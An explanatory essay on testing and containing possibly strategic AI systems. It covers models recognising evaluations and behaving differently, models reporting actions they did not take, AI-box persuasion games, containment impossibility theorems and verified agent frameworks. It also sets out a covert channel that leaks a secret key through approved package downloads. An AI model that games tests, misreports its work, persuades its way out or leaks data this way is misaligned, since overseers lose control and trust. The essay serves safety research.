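Suppose an operator thinks there is a 60% chance that a system is well-disposed, a 20% chance that it is careless, and a 20% chance that it is strategic, meaning that it behaves well only while misbehaving wouldn't benefit it. A careless system that did harm in one run out of 100 would have about a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 runs without doing harm, so a clean record practically rules out carelessness. The chance that the system is well-disposed then rises to 75%, and the chance that it is strategic rises to 25%.

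The tests were worth running because they lowered the chance that something is wrong from 40% to 25%. But the probability of the strategic case rose from 20% to 25%, and another million clean runs wouldn't lower it if both remaining kinds of system always pass. Yudkowsky compares this to a deal on Wednesday in which someone is supposed to give you a billion dollars but could steal ten billion instead. You can't reassure yourself by asking for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, since a con man would hand them over as readily as an altruist.

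A con man who never slips is the extreme case, though. If a strategic system sometimes mistakes a test for the real thing, or can't keep up the act, then a clean record does count against the strategic hypothesis. With the same starting beliefs, and carelessness ruled out, 1,000 clean runs leave the operator here:

| Chance per run that a strategic system gives itself away | Well-disposed | Strategic |
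|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.01% | 77% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 11% |
| 1% | Over 99.99% | Under 0.01% |

For a weak system the bottom row is the realistic one, which is why ordinary testing works as well as it does. A more capable system would probably slip less often, so the same record from it is weaker evidence. The operator's starting beliefs matter just as much. An operator who initially assigned 79% probability to a good disposition and 1% to strategy would end with 1.25% on strategy, and might reasonably go ahead.

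### Danaher's worry

Danaher objects that this reasoning seems to make the treacherous turn immune to evidence. He compares it to sceptical theism. Some atheists argue that suffering that seems pointless probably is pointless, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little to tell whether suffering that seems pointless really is. In Danaher's view, Bostrom rejects the same kind of inference when he argues that an AI that seems benevolent may not be, because people can't see how its present behaviour fits its long-term plans.

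Critics say sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. Someone who finds a badly injured child in the woods could never be sure that a rescue wouldn't prevent some greater good. Danaher sees a similar problem for Bostrom, who allows that an AI might hide its abilities as well as its aims. In that case, a self-driving car might already be hiding both until it can act on them. Perhaps this is absurd, and people should ignore it much as they ignore Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Or perhaps Bostrom is right, and people should be far more worried than he is and shut down AI research. Danaher doesn't choose between these conclusions, but asks what standard a merely possible scenario has to meet before anyone should act on it.

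Yudkowsky concedes that watching a strategic system's outward behaviour in the short term can't give strong evidence about its long-term behaviour, and he thinks the same is true of people. But he rejects the comparison with theism, because it is easy to see why a con artist would cultivate a warm handshake and much harder to explain why a benevolent God would create smallpox. This also seems a fair answer to the comparison with Hume, because the sun, unlike a strategic system, has no motive to appear reliable.

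He also thinks some evidence could in principle help. In his example, an investor deals only with entrepreneurs who have worn a thought recorder since birth, so the recording would include their first thought about fooling such recorders. The equivalent for an AI is a permanent log of its reasoning that captures its first intention to hide something before it can conceal that intention. Bostrom was less hopeful, warning in a passage Danaher quotes that a smart enough AI would suspect such surveillance and adjust its thinking. If so, the recording has to start while the system is still too weak to adjust its thinking in this way.

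The other approach is to raise the numbers in the left-hand column of the table by testing the system in settings it can't tell from real use. How well either approach works is an empirical question, which researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 studying.

### How well models recognise tests

Larger models are better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports measurements on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. The models' internal activity differed more clearly between tests and real use as model size increased, following a fairly regular curve.

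Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly crude, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. This measures what the model can work out when asked, and it may notice less while working on a task. Without being asked, it reasoned that it was under evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs in the two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

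Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, investigated what lets a model recognise a test. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code and had a second model simulate the user and the computer. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in this simulated setup, three Anthropic models could barely distinguish the results from the institute's own real Claude Code sessions. The most accurate, a preview of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

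The imitation worked less well for the tasks the institute cared about most, in which the model had a chance to sabotage AI safety research. Models recognised these as tests much more easily, often because the stakes were unusually high. Making the tests more realistic can't fix this, since few if any models do such work in real deployments yet. Souly and colleagues point out that if models are later given this work, they may suspect that the real tasks are tests too, and the tests would then be representative. They found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but they couldn't rule out that a model would sabotage research only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

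Models have become less reliable at saying when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's finding that Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards, while its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Between the two models, the rate at which the model mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who relied only on unprompted mentions would have concluded that models were getting worse at recognising tests.

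### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Some experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert behaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning about being tested from a model's train of thought. The talk also reports that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing less and misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that this increase appeared only in some cases.

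Other results are weaker. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by the independent evaluator Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of alignment testing in 14% of samples and deceived less often in those samples. But this correlation came from differences between test environments and was not consistent within any one environment, and Apollo stopped treating it as clear evidence that the model was adjusting its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues also cite work on open models in which adding or deleting remarks about testing had at most small effects.

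So recognising a test probably makes some models look safer in some tests, by amounts nobody can predict. This reduces the value of a clean record, though it falls well short of showing a treacherous turn. A model might behave better in an obvious test simply because its training rewarded good behaviour in similar-looking situations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often talked about being tested.

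### Tests closer to real use

Williams and colleagues have the simplest remedy. They take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and let the unreleased model write the next reply. In these simulations, GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The simulations were also decent at forecasting misbehaviour. When the real frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

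This brings the test much closer to barrel B, as long as barrel B looks like last month's traffic. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of showing up in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also don't include options that the new model has and its predecessor lacked, so the method helps least with "more options, more problems". Williams and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, so they use another model to simulate the systems' responses. When that model had enough real data to imitate, a GPT-5.4-based judge could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

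Invented scenarios are harder to disguise as real use. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a scenario and choose the most realistic version. They then asked the model whether the test transcript or one from a real conversation was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

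| Model | Tests judged more realistic, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The more realistic tests revealed different misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.6 complied with harmful requests embedded in routine work, after refusing more blatant versions of them. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't taken. GPT-5.5 looked better, mainly because the new scenarios no longer provoked it into drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. The requests had changed along with the realism, so models failing to recognise the test can't explain all of these differences. Whatever the cause, Sonnet's original refusals poorly predicted what it would do when the harm was less obvious.

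### Looking inside the model

Crude versions of Yudkowsky's thought recorder exist. Heidari and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer of each model, the detectors separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that the model suspected a test. The approach is attractive because the models carry information that doesn't appear in their answers. But the detectors' readings hardly predicted which answers would mention testing, so it isn't clear whether they measure suspicion or only the style of a question.

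Companies already use such readings to judge their models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, internal signs suggested that the model privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. About 6.5% of turns showed such signs only internally, and 0.8% only in words. Anthropic thought the overall rate was low enough, together with its other evidence, to claim a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in edge cases. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates significant and said that the model didn't always put its awareness into words.

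Checking whether methods of this kind work requires knowing when a model actually recognises a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to mention this belief in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods on its internal activity, without supplying the sign's meaning. None could reliably identify the runs in which the sign would appear. This should have been an easy case, since the model relied on conspicuous clues and had no reason to evade the detectors. Until such methods succeed in this case, a figure like Anthropic's 29% is a rough estimate, and a "no suspicion" reading on a particular run adds little to the evidence from the model's clean behaviour.

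## The claim that a superintelligent system cannot be contained at all

An operator who can't tell from a system's record or internal activity whether it is safe to release could keep it contained. Some researchers think even this would fail against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in almost every field. Part of their case is a theorem about how well one program can predict another. The rest is the older and simpler worry that a system has to communicate with people to be useful, and a clever enough one could talk them into letting it out.

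### The theorem

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give the best-known formal argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which began as a 2016 preprint. They model a superintelligent machine as a program $R$ that receives data $D$ about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it takes two procedures. $\text{Harm}(R,D)$ must determine, in finite time and without error, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm people. $\text{Control}(R,D)$ then blocks the run if it would and otherwise allows it. Determining harm is the harming problem, and the two tasks together are the containment problem.

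The proof borrows from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly in every case. (Roughly, if one existed, somebody could write a program that applied it to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$.
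2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs $T$ on $I$ and, once that has finished, executes an instruction called HarmHumans().
3. Running $T$ on $I$ harms nobody by itself, because the computation is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if $T$ stops, and only then.
4. If the procedure Harm existed, applying it to HaltHarm would reveal whether $T$ stops on $I$, for every $T$ and $I$.
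5. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that both a superintelligence's program and the state of the world can be arbitrarily complex. The machine must therefore be able to run any program on any input, and its language must include at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no procedure can solve the containment problem. Their claim is slightly weaker in the 2021 version than in the preprint. They call "total containment" impossible, but add that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero.

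### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether running it would cause harm, but a sandbox can prevent harm without making that decision. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if some strategy blocks its harmful runs and allows all the others. A sandbox with no network connection blocks harmless messages along with harmful ones, so it doesn't meet this definition even if it prevents all harm. The proof relies on this kind of isolation, since step 3 assumes that a computation cut off from the world can't harm anyone. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of such theorems, describes uncontainability more narrowly, as the inability to prevent harm by recognising a superintelligence's intent ahead of time.

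The proof also depends on assuming that the instruction HarmHumans() exists, which, in the notation used earlier, puts a harmful action in $A(E)$ from the start. If the environment offers no such action, nobody can write HaltHarm, and the operator doesn't need to predict which of the harmless actions the program will take. The theorem has no bearing on whether any real environment is like that.

The theorem also doesn't identify a level of capability above which containment becomes impossible. HaltHarm is two instructions long and has no intelligence, and someone could write it in the same language as a payroll program. If the result meant that nobody could contain a superintelligence, it would also mean that nobody could contain payroll software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and feel safe in practice. They doubt that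 this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but they base that doubt on how adaptable such a system would be, and they accept that computability theory can't settle the matter.

An operator is also concerned with one particular program, not all possible programs. The paper's own example is the "busy beaver", the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, but people can still identify them for particular sizes. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines were unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, finished the five-state case in 2024.

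Designers can also avoid the hard cases. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) agrees that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but proposes building AIs only from operations already proved to be aligned, and forcing them to stop after finitely many steps. Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that formal proofs work for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty has to take in the state of the world and can't be so restricted. This may well be right, but it is a claim about what a machine needs in order to be useful, and the theorem doesn't establish it.

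The newest version of the formal argument concerns systems that rewrite themselves. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) grants that a verifier can check one fixed, finite system, though perhaps not in any practical amount of time. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether the next version of a system certified as safe will also be safe. He also shows that for any honest checker that looks at finitely many inputs, there is a system that behaves well on exactly those inputs and badly on others. He doesn't suggest that such a system is likely to arise by accident, and he separates the limits of verification from the question of whether any particular system is insecure, which he thinks no theorem can settle in advance. His result undermines confidence that rests on having checked the program. A guarantee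 of impossibility doesn't depend on $c$, so it still holds if the system only rewrites itself.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the mathematics more directly. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour. Fox objects that containment isn't such a property, because two programs can give identical outputs while only one of them writes a secret into memory where somebody could read it. He concludes that it remains open whether a procedure could recognise contained machines. But the halting argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, and it seems to hold under his definition too. If HaltHarm prints a secret instead of harming people, a procedure that recognised contained programs would again solve the halting problem, as long as running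 $T$ doesn't itself expose the secret.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't remain safely in control of a superior intelligence while benefiting from it. He concedes that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable. His argument concerns the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He wants complete certainty that such a system is safe because he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake. He regards limits on what the system can do as temporary measures at best.

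In his central argument, he distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when its passenger tells it to stop. Under explicit control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls onto the shoulder first. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it has already stopped at a gym without being told to, because it infers that the passenger would benefit from exercise. Letting the car decide more reduces the harm a careless order can do, but leaves the passenger less in control.

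Yampolskiy tries to prove that explicit control can't be complete by imagining the order "Disobey!" An AI that obeys this order thereby disobeys, and an AI that disobeys isn't under control either. The paradox is sound, but a dog or a junior clerk couldn't follow the order either, and that puts nobody in danger. The paradox is also about obedience, which a sandbox doesn't rely on. The trade-off in the car example is more persuasive, but it shows only that something must be given up, not that the loss is always too great.

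Yampolskiy also compares permanent AI safety to a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, sets out this argument premise by premise. Guaranteeing safety would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a failure. Even a small yearly risk does add up if it stays constant. A 1% chance of failure each year becomes about 63% over a century, and a 0.1% chance becomes almost 10%. Lowering the yearly risk therefore makes failure much less likely, a benefit that is overlooked when only certainty counts as safety. Another premise is that a self-modifying system can always store parts of its code in its environment, which assumes that a contained system already has a way out.

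### Useful output as a way out

Fox criticizes the theorem but still suspects that containment is undecidable, because a machine that talks to people might convince one of them to reprogram it. The philosopher David Chalmers considered this problem in 2010, when he proposed starting advanced AIs in simulated test worlds like the one in Danaher's safety test objection. He concluded that a truly leakproof simulation is either impossible or pointless, because even observing the system lets some information out, and a system that has no effect on anyone is useless.

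Chalmers thought that information leaking *in* mattered too. A superintelligence that had read human writing could model its observers and behave in whatever way would get them to release it, even if it couldn't communicate with them directly. Its designers would therefore have to keep it ignorant of people, and even then it might learn something about them from quirks in the design of its simulated world. Chalmers expected that a superintelligence that wanted to escape would succeed. He was more hopeful about earlier and weaker systems, and thought that starting them in a simulation was almost certainly safer than giving them bodies. Unlike the theorem, his argument makes containment depend on capability, though he doesn't say how capable a system would have to be before containment started to fail.

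The best-known evidence that an AI might talk its way out of containment comes from a game. Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer who doubted that any AI could do this played the gatekeeper. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a later player's account, summarises the rules. The players talk by text for two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep talking throughout. The AI's player can't offer real bribes or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out.

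Yudkowsky won the first two games, in 2002, for stakes of $10 and $20. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he reports that people then began offering him thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. Three wins out of five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't.

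Nobody outside the games knows how Yudkowsky won. Both players agree to reveal only the result, since he didn't want to hear from people who had read the transcript and were sure they would have held out. He has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "did it the hard way". The games are weak evidence because, without a transcript, nobody can check whether the winning argument would work for a real AI, or whether it worked because the gatekeeper knew nothing would happen. Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, and thinks escaping is far easier than most people assume. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter there pointed out that a real gatekeeper could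 sleep on a proposal and discuss it with other people, which the rules forbid.

Still, if Yudkowsky reports the games accurately, an ordinary person can sometimes do this to another ordinary person in an evening.

### How persuasive current models are

The evidence about persuasion in general is now much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters, in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, a member of the public rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and received paid preparation time and cash bonuses for doing well.

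| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. No human persuader outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain. When participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the same charity raised it by 7 pence.

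Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found similar results with 19,145 participants and seven models. In their August 2025 experiment, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots could present more material, since they typically wrote about 600 words and the video lasted a minute at most. But an earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between an older model and human persuaders, so newer models may well be more persuasive. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written by a language model also outperformed human ones, including some by writers trained in behavioural science.

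None of these experiments tested whether a model could talk its way out of containment. Participants weren't told to resist, and changing their minds cost them at most £1. An operator who has been warned about manipulation and would lose their job for giving in would be much harder to persuade. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a gatekeeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to release the system. The studies do weaken one argument for confidence in containment, that skilled people are still better than machines at persuasion.

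### Narrower outputs and what they cost

One reply to the argument from persuasion is to restrict how much the AI can say. In the experiments, limiting the AI to about 55 words per message instead of 294, and making it wait about a minute and a half before each reply, removed its advantage over the coached debaters. The advantage apparently came from volume, since the limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. But the AI's effect fell by only about 30%, even though its messages were 81% shorter and its replies were delayed, so an operator who wants to be safe from persuasion would have to leave the AI no room to make an argument.

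Yampolskiy once suggested allowing a superintelligent system to give only yes-or-no answers. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. That is too little information to argue with anyone, but it is enough to pick the best of 1,024 candidate drugs, which would be very useful, or the worst. Suppose one candidate has a delayed toxic effect that people can't detect. A random choice would land on it about 0.1% of the time, but a hostile system that could recognise it would choose it every time. Multiple choice therefore protects people only if every option is safe to act on, whoever is choosing, and the interface transmits nothing except the choice. Engineers can try to prove the second condition.

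Another reply is to have several gatekeepers. If an AI could win over any one of them 60% of the time, as in Yudkowsky's games, and they decided independently, requiring all three to agree would cut its chances to about 22%. Letting any of the three open the box alone would raise its chances to about 94%. But the gatekeepers may not decide independently, because an argument that works on one may work on the others, and a gatekeeper who has been won over becomes another advocate for release. It would be safer still to give the people who read the system's output no power to release it.

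All of these measures make the system less useful. The sandboxed coding agent could choose between repairs that people had already written, but it couldn't write one, which is what its users want it for. If it wrote code that somebody ran on another machine, that code could act outside the sandbox without the agent having to persuade anyone. Babcock and colleagues classed multiple-choice answers as heavy containment, and Fox goes further, calling a completely contained machine pointless in practice because it couldn't use any information about the real world. Fox's claim seems too strong for the drug example, in which the operators supply the candidates and whatever data they choose, and get back ten bits. But a developer whose competitors sell unrestricted agents would have to accept getting only ten bits from its own system.

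## The reply that containment can be proved against every possible action

The strongest chess program can't move a rook diagonally, because the software that runs the game doesn't accept the move. Supporters of provable containment want to restrict AI agents in the same way. If a layer of software handles all of an agent's requests, and engineers prove that it never carries out a harmful one, a more capable agent gains nothing by choosing its requests more cleverly. The condition $A(E) \cap H = \varnothing$ becomes a theorem about that software, and $c$ doesn't appear in it. The undecidability theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, because it concerns arbitrary programs.

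Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare the idea to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when the active controls fail, whatever the cause. They apply it to an agent framework, the software that turns a model's requests into actions such as opening a file or calling a tool. A large AI model is too opaque for anyone to prove much about what it will do, but a framework is conventional code, and computer scientists have been proving properties of such code for decades.

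### Requests from an unknown source

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof represents the AI model as a procedure without code, specified only to return some value of the type "Action". Dafny therefore accepts a claim about the framework only if it holds for every such value. Programmers call this havoc semantics. The proof assumes nothing about the model's training, aims or intelligence, so it covers a brilliant and hostile model as well as one that produces requests at random.

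An Action is a structured request, such as "read" together with the path of a file. Suppose the coding agent can make three kinds of request:

| Request | When the layer carries it out |
|---|---|
| Read(path) | The file is in the project folder |
| Write(path, text) | The file is in the project folder |
| Fetch(name) | The package is on the approved list, and the run has fetched fewer than 20 packages |

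A request that doesn't meet its condition has no effect. Under the operator's policy, the agent must not touch files outside the project folder, download unapproved packages or download more than 20 packages in a run.

We can check the policy one type of request at a time. A Read request for a file in the project folder only reads that file, which the policy allows, and a Read request for any other file does nothing. Write requests work the same way, whatever text the agent supplies. A Fetch request that meets its condition downloads an approved package and raises the count by one, and any other Fetch request does nothing. The count starts at 0 and goes up only when it is below 20, so it can't exceed 20.

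The agent can make an unlimited number of different requests, since the text can be anything, but every request falls under one of these six cases. This is true even if the agent has studied the layer's source code and makes a billion attempts.

### The theorem

The toy layer is so close to its own policy that the proof is trivial. A real framework has loops, stored data and early exits, so Moon and Varshney model it twice. The abstract model contains little more than the rules, so it is easy to prove that it obeys the policy. The concrete model follows how the framework actually works. They then prove that the concrete model refines the abstract one, meaning that it never does anything without a counterpart in the abstract model.

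Write $s \xrightarrow[a]{e} s'$ for a step in which the software is in state $s$, receives action $a$, produces the outside effect $e$ and ends in state $s'$. A rejected request is a step whose effect is "nothing". A policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ is a yes-or-no condition on such a step. With $M$ marking the abstract model and $I$ the concrete one, refinement has three conditions:

1. The two models start in corresponding states.
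2. Whenever the models are in corresponding states and the concrete one takes a step on action $a$, the abstract one can take a step on the same action, with a corresponding effect, so that they end in corresponding states again.
3. If the abstract step obeys $\Pi_M$, the matching concrete step obeys $\Pi_I$.

If the abstract model satisfies $\Pi_M$ for every sequence of actions, and the concrete model refines the abstract one, then by the soundness theorem every step of the concrete model satisfies $\Pi_I$, no matter what chooses the actions.

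For any run of the concrete model, condition 1 gives the abstract model a matching starting state, and condition 2 ensures that it can match each step using the same action. The abstract model therefore has a run with exactly the sequence of actions the AI chose. The abstract model satisfies its policy on every sequence of actions, including this one, so by condition 3 the concrete run does too.

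The abstract proof covers every sequence of actions the AI could take, so it doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is. It applies whether the AI picks its actions by chance or after a year of planning.

### What the proof covered in practice

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an application as a graph of steps and uses the action it receives to choose the next step. Their version has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only under a chosen workspace folder, call only listed tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny translates the verified source into the Python that runs. When Moon and Varshney gave the program a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted effects.

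A pipeline built on two Claude models did most of the proving. It read the framework's source and wrote the specification, the formal models and the proofs. In four runs on two small applications, Dafny accepted every final proof, usually in one or two seconds per path through the program. Because Dafny checks each proof, nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, but someone still has to make sure it proves the right property.

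To guard against this, the step that wrote the safety property had no access to the framework's code when the pipeline ran in its normal mode, so the property couldn't simply restate what the code did. Automated checks also deliberately damaged each proof and confirmed that Dafny rejected it.

For comparison, Moon and Varshney also let that step see the code, and one failure got through the checks. The second application was supposed to open only documents on an approved list, but the template for safety properties had a place for tool calls and none for documents. Without access to the code, the AI recorded each opened document as a tool call, and the property worked as intended. With access, it recognized that the template didn't fit and left the record of tool calls empty. Dafny then confirmed that every recorded tool call was approved, which was true because there were none. Every check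 passed, but the proof did not limit which documents the agent could open. Moon and Varshney call this "silent abstention" and recommend also checking that each property applies to something.

### How capability can matter again

Let $A'$ be the sequences of effects that the verified layer can produce, and let $P$ be the sequences that the policy forbids. The theorem establishes that

$$A' \cap P = \varnothing.$$

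The operator wants $A(E) \cap H = \varnothing$, meaning that no action available to the agent is harmful. This follows only with two further premises, which the theorem doesn't prove. The first is $A(E) \subseteq A'$, meaning that the agent can't affect anything except through the layer. The second is $H \subseteq P$, meaning that the policy forbids everything harmful. If either premise is false, harmful actions exist and the system is safe only as long as the agent can't find them, so the guarantee depends on the agent's capability $c$.

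Moon and Varshney call the premise about the layer "effect exclusivity." They acknowledge that the theorem does not cover direct calls to Python, open access to files or the network, operating system bugs, or hardware faults. One of their examples is Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade before its disclosure in April 2026.

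The premise fails as soon as the coding agent becomes useful. If "run the tests" is added to the three requests in the table, the agent can execute code that it wrote, and this code can try to open files and connections without sending the layer a request. Moon and Varshney accept that an interface offering a general command line reduces the guarantee to whatever the command line permits. The sandbox underneath then has to contain the agent, and engineers normally test and audit sandboxes but don't prove them correct. Moon and Varshney recommend using both the layer and the sandbox.

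Popular agents are some way from meeting this premise. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose treating the model as an untrusted user and the agent's runtime as the core of an operating system, which checks everything the model asks for. They examined four widely used agents that people run on their own computers and found that several protections failed even against attackers with modest abilities. Some agents of this kind can also install new skills or rewrite their own code, and a proof about a fixed list of actions doesn't cover an agent that can add to the list. Pirch and colleagues do think established operating-system techniques could fix many of the weaknesses they found.

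Even with full mediation, the theorem depends on a trusted base, meaning everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold. Moon and Varshney's trusted base includes the policy, the definitions of which states and effects correspond, the code that turns the model's text into an Action, and Dafny's own checker and compiler. Python, the operating system and the hardware lie below these.

The people who set the limits belong on the list too. The PocketFlow theorem takes the workspace folder, the permitted tools and the maximum number of steps as given, and it holds for any values of these. If an operator adds a command line to the permitted tools because the agent keeps requesting one, the proof is still valid, but the guarantee no longer rules out much.

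The policy can also fall short of what its author meant. The lemma that Moon and Varshney print requires each file path the agent reads to begin with the name of the workspace folder. This condition applies only to the path's text, so a path can satisfy it and still lead to a file in another folder, for example through a link, unless another component resolves the link before the check. Dafny would still accept the proof, because the paths do begin as the lemma requires.

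### Harm made of permitted steps

An agent can also do harm without breaking the policy at any step. Suppose someone has left a 128-bit secret key in the project folder, and the approved list has 4,096 packages. Each choice of package conveys 12 bits, because $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, so eleven choices convey 132 bits, which is enough for the key. The agent reads the key, which the policy allows, and then fetches eleven approved packages in a sequence that encodes it. Anyone who can see the download log and knows the encoding can recover the key. Lampson's example of a program that hides data in its bill works the same way.

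The proof is still useful here because it limits how much the agent can leak. Twenty fetches convey at most 240 bits, or 30 bytes, so leaking a million bytes of source code this way would take more than 33,000 runs. That limit holds however clever the agent is, but Moon and Varshney's model leaves out what the agent could signal by the timing of its requests.

The operator can also close the channel. Because a policy can refer to the software's state, it can forbid any download after the agent has read a sensitive file. It is simpler to download the packages the project needs before the agent starts and remove Fetch from the interface. Moon and Varshney expect their method to lead designers to narrow the set of actions in this way, because a narrower set gives a stronger guarantee. But someone has to think of the channel before they can write a policy against it, which was also Lampson's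 difficulty.

Some harms don't fit into such a policy. A rule about files and tools can't determine whether the agent's answers are true or whether the repair it wrote contains a hidden fault. Moon and Varshney leave such properties to other methods.

### Proofs about the world outside

A more ambitious programme would include the consequences of an AI's outputs in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

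Proponents of proof argue that tests alone can't justify confidence that containment will hold against every possible action, and they point to the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

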